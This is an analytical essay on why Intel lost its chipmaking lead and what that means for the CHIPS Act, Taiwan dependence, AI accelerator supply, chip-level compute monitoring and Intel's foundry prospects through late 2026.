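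SemiAnalysis attributes Intel's loss of the lead to its culture and board. Under Andy Grove, chief executive from 1987, employees argued openly, often loudly, and backed their views with numbers. According to SemiAnalysis, this gave way to internal politics under Paul Otellini, who took over in 2005, and got worse under Krzanich. It also faults the board for letting this happen. In late 2024, seven of the board's eleven members had no relevant experience in semiconductors.

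American Affairs dates Intel's loss of focus to the same period. When AMD beat Intel to an important processor improvement in the early 2000s, Intel responded with large rebates to PC makers that bought mainly from Intel. It later paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle the resulting lawsuit. American Affairs argues that this drew resources and attention away from technology.

This history fits poorly with Intel's manufacturing record, which was at its best in those years. The 45nm, 32nm and 22nm processes all arrived on schedule under Otellini. Cultural decline may take a decade to affect manufacturing, but an explanation with such a flexible delay is hard to test, because it would fit almost any failure, including the one at 7nm. The most concrete and best-supported part of the explanation is that Intel lacked formal planning for failure before Kelleher's changes. That would have hurt both 10nm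 and 7nm, whatever caused the individual defects.

### Fabs that outgrew Intel's sales

The summer 2025 article in American Affairs attributes Intel's loss of the lead more to economics than to culture. It builds on Gelsinger's analysis and argues that the smallest fab that can make chips cheaply has become too big for Intel to fill with its own products.

EUV machines are a large part of the reason. They cost so much that a small fab can afford only a few, and when one breaks down, production stalls. A large fab can keep spare capacity for a much smaller share of its total cost. It also processes more wafers, so its engineers learn faster. TSMC calls its largest sites giga-fabs, a term that meant 80,000 wafers a month in 2006 and now means more than 100,000. A leading-edge fab of that size costs $20 billion to $30 billion.

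The article compares the output of one such fab with Intel's sales:

1. At 100,000 wafers a month, the fab processes 1.2 million wafers a year.
2. About 264 processors fit on a wafer if each measures 15 by 15 mm, a typical size for Intel.
3. With a yield of 85 per cent, the fab produces 1.2 million × 264 × 0.85, or about 269 million working processors a year. (The article prints 262 million, but its inputs give the higher figure.)

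Intel sold an estimated 190 to 230 million x86 processors in 2023, down from 300 to 400 million in 2014. Its entire 2023 output would have filled 71 to 85 per cent of one giga-fab, of which TSMC has four.

The estimate depends on the size of the chips. If one processor in ten were a server chip with four times the area (an invented figure), Intel would need 30 per cent more wafers, and its sales would roughly fill the fab. On the other hand, Intel never makes all its products on the newest process at once, which reduces the number of wafers it needs from such a fab. Even if the estimate is somewhat too high or too low, Intel had enough business for about one efficient fab.

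Loss of scale does not explain the delays themselves, though, because the delays came first. Intel's sales were near their peak when it was developing 10nm, and in 2018 it could not make enough 14nm chips to meet demand. The 7nm process slipped in 2020, before the slump of 2022 and 2023. The loss of scale does explain why Intel found it so hard to recover, since each new process cost more and the company had fewer chips over which to spread the cost.

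Making chips for other companies was the obvious way to fill the fabs, and Intel had tried it. In 2013 it began offering its 14nm process to outside customers. Only a few placed orders, so high costs were spread over a small volume, and Intel closed the business in 2018, before 10nm was finished.

Customers had several reasons to avoid Intel's fabs. They had to show their designs to a company that might compete with them, and they had reason to fear that Intel would put its own wafers first. Intel's process was also a poor fit for their chips. Tom's Hardware notes that processes tuned for PC and server processors may support a narrower range of voltages and fewer types of transistor, and that fewer ready-made circuit designs from other suppliers work with them. TSMC accepts the extra work of serving dozens of different customers because it has no other business. Intel's strict design rules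 had helped it lead when its own processors could fill its fabs, but they now made it harder to sell capacity to other companies. Low volume worsened Intel's process delays, and delays such as the one at 10nm kept volume low by discouraging customers, since a fabless company cannot sell a product designed for a late process until that process works.

Meanwhile, Swan's 2020 fallback of using outside fabs became normal practice. They made 20 to 25 per cent of the silicon in Intel's chips by June 2023 and about 30 per cent by April 2024. According to the journal's earlier article, the outsourced silicon included most or all of Intel's most advanced designs, such as its Gaudi AI accelerators, graphics processors and Lunar Lake laptop chips.

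According to SemiAnalysis, Lunar Lake caught up with rival chips on battery life but had a gross margin only in the teens. Intel had earned 50 to 60 per cent in its best years, but now it had to pay TSMC's profit margin as well as the cost of manufacturing. American Affairs cites a Reuters report that TSMC had been giving Intel a 40 per cent discount and withdrew it after Gelsinger publicly questioned whether it was wise to rely on Taiwan. Losing that discount would raise the price by two-thirds. Intel was paying TSMC while its own older production lines had spare capacity.

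## Intel's decline in arguments about the CHIPS Act, Taiwan and AI chips

Intel's troubles became a national policy issue within months of the company's announcement of the 7nm delay. In January 2021, *Intel's Woes Offer an Opportunity for Resilience*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, treated a hedge fund's warning about Intel as a sign that America could lose its technological edge. The paper called for "buy American" rules and incentives to keep chipmaking in the country.

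In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, presented its final report. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary who helped lead the commission, said that the United States was two generations ahead of China in advanced hardware but "110 miles away" from being "maybe two generations behind", as quoted by the consultancy WestExec. He was referring to the distance between China and Taiwan. The American lead depended on chips bought from TSMC, since Intel was by then a full node behind. According to a hearing paper of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) from that December, none of the few fabs making the most advanced chips was in the United States.

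### The CHIPS Act and the government's shares in Intel

Congress responded with the CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), it provided $39 billion to help companies build or expand chip factories in the United States. It also created a tax credit worth 25 per cent of the investment. Congress later raised the credit to 35 per cent, but only for projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026.

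By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies, plus $5.5 billion in loans to two of them. About 59 per cent of the award money was for leading-edge logic chips. Intel's award was up to $7.9 billion and Samsung's $4.7 billion, while TSMC's package came to $11.6 billion including loans. The department did not announce its first final award until September 2024, two years after the law passed, and it announced Intel's that November.

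In August 2025 the Trump administration exchanged Intel's funding for shares. Intel would get $5.7 billion from its factory award and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to secure advanced chips for the military. In return for this $8.9 billion, the government would get 9.9 per cent of the company and become its largest shareholder.

The exchange released Intel from the construction milestones attached to its original award and gave the government some influence over Intel's ownership instead. If Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent, the government can buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share. Intel's finance chief said the exchange was meant to discourage a sale of the fabs.

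The grant lowered the cost of building fabs, but neither it nor the shareholding brought in the customers Intel's fabs most lacked. In February 2025 Intel had postponed its new Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand, and in July it said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers.

Supporters of the CHIPS Act often point out that America's share of world chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2022. Intel's delays can't explain much of that fall, because Intel led the world in process technology for most of those years. The figure covers all kinds of chips, and most new capacity went to East Asia whether or not Intel was ahead.

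### The argument from AI

The case for supporting Intel now rests largely on AI, and it has four steps:

1. American companies design most AI accelerators, the chips specialised for training or running AI models.
2. TSMC makes those chips, mainly in Taiwan.
3. A Chinese blockade or invasion could stop the supply.
4. Intel is the only American-owned company that could become an alternative at the leading edge.

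The evidence for the first two steps is strong. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) describes how Nvidia dominates the market and how Google, Amazon and Microsoft design accelerators for their own data centres. In *Former Intel board members*, four former Intel directors (Barshefsky, Hundt and colleagues, 2025) say that TSMC makes nearly 100 per cent of Nvidia's graphics processors, the chips most used for AI.

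Fabrication is only one of the bottlenecks. An accelerator also needs stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and advanced packaging to join them into one working unit. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled these shares as of July 2026:

| Step | Largest share |
|---|---|
| Selling AI accelerators | 86 per cent, one company |
| Advanced packaging of the type most accelerators use | 90 per cent, TSMC |
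| High-bandwidth memory | About 57 per cent, one of three suppliers |
| EUV machines | 100 per cent, ASML |

Akimitsu measures concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. TSMC's 90% share of packaging contributes 8,100 by itself.

Akimitsu also explains why a stoppage worries people more than a price rise. If a hypothetical input makes up 2 per cent of a product's cost, a 10 per cent rise in its price adds only about 0.2 per cent to the total. But if the input is essential and nobody can supply it, the product can't be made. A blockade of Taiwan would cause this kind of stoppage. Accelerators already in data centres would keep running, so the damage would first affect expansion and replacements, then grow over time.

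The third step is a judgement about risk, which market share figures can't settle. American Affairs points to China's growing number of invasion exercises and to its navy of 395 ships, against 296 for the United States. These facts are better evidence of China's capabilities than of its intentions. An earthquake could also interrupt production.

### Where the 92 per cent comes from

Many accounts say Taiwan makes 92 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Akimitsu includes the figure among market data for 2025 but credits it to work published in 2021.

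The 92 per cent figure comes from a report published that year by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body. It refers to Taiwan's share of global capacity in 2019 for making logic chips at nodes below 10nm. South Korea had the other 8 per cent.

A category for chips below 10nm excluded Intel's 10nm process because of its name, even though the process was roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7nm. Counting it would have lowered Taiwan's share, but probably not by enough to change the argument, since Intel's 10nm output was still small.

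The figure is out of date for 2026, because TSMC now also makes chips in Arizona and Intel has its 18A process in production. Barshefsky and her co-authors gave a figure of over 90 per cent in 2025, but for TSMC's share rather than Taiwan's. When TSMC moves production from Taiwan to Arizona, Taiwan's share falls and TSMC's stays the same. The difference matters because a blockade would threaten the factories in Taiwan, while concerns about TSMC's bargaining power apply wherever it builds.

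### What Intel's delays changed

America didn't lose its supply of AI chips when Intel fell behind, although the four steps can give that impression. Nvidia never owned a fab, and it relied on outside manufacturers throughout the years when Intel led the world. Intel's delays removed a possible alternative to TSMC, but they didn't create Nvidia's dependence on it.

It is hard to say how good that alternative would have been. Few outside customers had ordered chips from Intel even while it had the lead. If 10nm had arrived on time, Intel would have been more attractive to them, but its fabs would still have been set up to make its own processors, and Nvidia might well have stayed with TSMC.

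Intel's delays increased dependence on Taiwan more for ordinary processors than for AI accelerators, as AMD gained sales and Apple and Intel itself turned to TSMC. AI data centres need both, so dependence on Taiwan for ordinary processors matters for AI too.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's plants near Phoenix are the most direct answer to the fear of a blockade, and they don't depend on Intel's recovery. But in July 2023 TSMC postponed the first fab from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. The second was delayed from 2026 to 2028. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, TSMC had brought it forward to 2027 by December 2025 because of demand for AI chips.

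TSMC's Arizona business also made its first profit, of more than $150 million, in the first half of 2025, according to Albergotti (2025) in *The US needs a chips game-changer. Intel isn't that*. That weakens the idea that leading chipmakers can't run a fab profitably in the United States, although TSMC had generous subsidies.

Barshefsky and her co-authors still argue that the plants "will not solve the problem". They say a company has to develop a new process in a fab close to its research teams, and TSMC's teams are in Taiwan. *Too Good to Lose*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, adds that the American fabs of TSMC and Samsung will be a small part of each company's capacity. Intel makes a similar argument in its own interest, that foreign companies bring capacity to the United States but keep their critical know-how at home.

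How serious these objections are depends on what the United States wants from the plants. A fab one generation behind Taiwan's could still make good AI accelerators, as long as Nvidia and others design chips for it. It would be useful in a blockade, especially a short one. In a long conflict the fab could keep running its existing process, but it would have lost most of the people who develop the next one. Intel is the only leading-edge chipmaker that bases its research in the United States, so only Intel addresses that problem.

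Volume is a more immediate weakness. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by CSIS, the government's goal was for the United States to make a fifth of the world's advanced processors by 2030, which would still leave four-fifths to be made elsewhere. Packaging also has to move to the United States, or wafers made in Arizona will still have to be shipped across the Pacific before they can be used. Amkor, a packaging company with a CHIPS Act award, has moved the expected start of its Arizona plant from 2027 to 2028.

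### Intel or another route

CSIS's researchers have made the fullest case for backing Intel. They see the company as the centre of a network of suppliers, engineers and knowledge that took decades to build and that no other American company could replace. CSIS's *Securing the U.S. Industrial Base in Semiconductors* describes Intel's problem as a catch-22: it needs customers to be viable, but customers want to know that it is viable before they commit. Government money can help, they argue, by giving customers confidence that the fabs will still be running in five years.

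They compare this with the rescue of the American car industry after 2008, which used about $80 billion of public money and cost taxpayers about $10 billion in the end. The comparison is weaker than it looks. The carmakers needed to survive a collapse in demand, while Intel also has to catch up with a technically superior competitor. CSIS concedes part of this, writing that customers choose TSMC for its service and technology and that Washington cannot force them to accept less. (The CSIS programme behind this work has received money from Intel, though CSIS says none of it paid for the commentary.)

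*Back & Forth 2*, by Shivakumar and Wessner, repeats the case for Intel and includes a reply from Christina Alfonso of the Council on Global Competition and Innovation. Alfonso warns that a strategy that depends entirely on Intel will fail if Intel fails. She would spread support across more companies, put more money into research and work with allied countries.

The warning is sensible, given Intel's record, but her examples aren't other sources of leading-edge chips. AMD and the AI start-ups she names design chips and depend on foundries to make them, so helping them grow could send more orders to TSMC. GlobalFoundries has fabs in the United States but stopped pursuing leading-edge chipmaking. Her suggestion to cooperate with allies is stronger, because no country is likely to make everything itself.

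Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, called the government's stake in Intel "only a partial, temporary fix". He compared it to the strategic oil reserve, which protects against a crisis without making the country a leading producer. He wanted a new American company to overtake TSMC, and suggested that even a fraction of the money planned for tax cuts could start one. He didn't say who would run it or what technology it would use. Intel has struggled to catch up despite decades of experience and tens of billions of dollars, so a new company seems less likely to succeed.

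Barshefsky and her co-authors proposed a more practical plan, in which a partnership of chip designers, Japanese investors and private equity, with government backing, would buy Intel's fabs and run them as an independent foundry. Customers such as Nvidia would then own part of their supplier and would no longer hand their designs to a competitor. This addresses a real reason for avoiding Intel but not the problem of yield, because a new owner would have inherited whatever problems the fabs had.

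The former directors' plan was published on 6 August 2025. Later that month the government negotiated the opposite arrangement, which penalizes Intel if it gives up majority ownership of the fabs. The government chose to keep design and manufacturing together at Intel, at least for a while, which preserves the conflict of interest the directors wanted to remove.

### The silicon shield

Moving chipmaking out of Taiwan may make Taiwan less safe. The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's fabs help to protect it, which the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book of that name. A war that destroyed the fabs would hurt China's own industry, and the United States has a strong reason to defend a supplier it can't replace. If the idea is right, each fab built in Arizona makes America less dependent on Taiwan's chips but weakens one of its reasons to come to Taiwan's aid.

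The Chinese half of the argument has weakened. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so China would lose less if their production stopped. Work warned that China could overtake the United States by absorbing Taiwan, which even suggests an incentive to attack. But this assumes the fabs would survive an invasion and keep running without foreign machines and parts, which is doubtful.

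The American half is hard to test, because ordinary military deterrence could explain equally well why China hasn't invaded. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also much older than TSMC, so chips alone are unlikely to decide whether China invades. Making the American chip supply safer still reduces Taiwan's protection, but probably only slightly while TSMC makes a minor share of its chips in Arizona.

### Monitoring AI chips

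Another possible benefit of concentrated production is that it makes advanced AI easier to regulate. Some researchers want governments to regulate AI through the chips it needs, because large computing sites are easier to detect than software and sellers can refuse to supply chips. When only a few companies can make those chips, a government that wants a monitoring device in every new accelerator has to persuade or compel only a handful of manufacturers and designers.

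*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 such mechanisms. One proposal would put thousands of small security blocks on each chip to count its computation and stop it when it reached a permitted amount. Space on the chip isn't the obstacle, since 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 accelerator, or 0.5 per cent.

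Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. Export controls also depend on that concentration, as does China's motive to build its own supply.

A stronger Intel would do little harm to schemes for monitoring AI chips, because it would add only one leading-edge manufacturer, and that manufacturer would be under American law. Chipmakers outside the reach of the United States and its allies would be a much bigger problem. A safer supply and easier monitoring therefore conflict less than they seem to, provided that the new fabs are in countries willing to cooperate.

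### Intel in late 2026

On 18 November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had signed its first outside customer for 18A, the process with which it is trying to return to the leading edge. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, reported that the customer would use 18A-P, an improved version. Tan did not name the customer (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*).

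In the Korean press, 박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, pointed out that Intel had given neither the contract's value nor a date for volume production. The process entered risk production, a trial stage before volume manufacturing, in June. Intel planned to start using it for its own products by the end of the year.

Earlier signs of interest are a reason for caution. In 2024 Intel said a dozen customers were using its 18A design tools, and CSIS described a multibillion-dollar deal to make chips for Amazon. If the November 2026 customer was the first to sign up for 18A, most of that interest had taken more than two years to lead to a firm order or had not led to one.

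On the day of Tan's announcement, Intel and Microsoft announced a long-term agreement covering server processors and packaging. Microsoft will package chips it designs itself with Intel's EMIB technology, which joins chips through small silicon bridges set into the package. The deal is separate from the 18A-P contract and may matter more for AI in the short run, because TSMC dominates packaging and a customer can use Intel's packaging without trusting Intel to make its most advanced chips.

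The next test is 14A, the process after 18A. In July 2025 Tan said that Intel would invest in it only if customers made confirmed commitments, which Barshefsky and her co-authors took as a sign of retreat. Intel has since become more confident. *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reported a year later that the company had promised volume production for 2028, and that its sales were up 25 per cent although it was still losing money. In September TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) listed eight large companies that were reportedly evaluating 14A, but Intel still needs customers to commit to orders.

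Demand has at least changed in Intel's favour. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (Luke James, 2026) noted that Intel had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity. On 4 December, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reported that some customers were considering buying shares in Intel or paying in advance to secure future production, and that Intel planned to spend more on new capacity. Buying shares or paying in advance would be better evidence of confidence than an evaluation, because customers would be risking their own money if Intel's next process came late.
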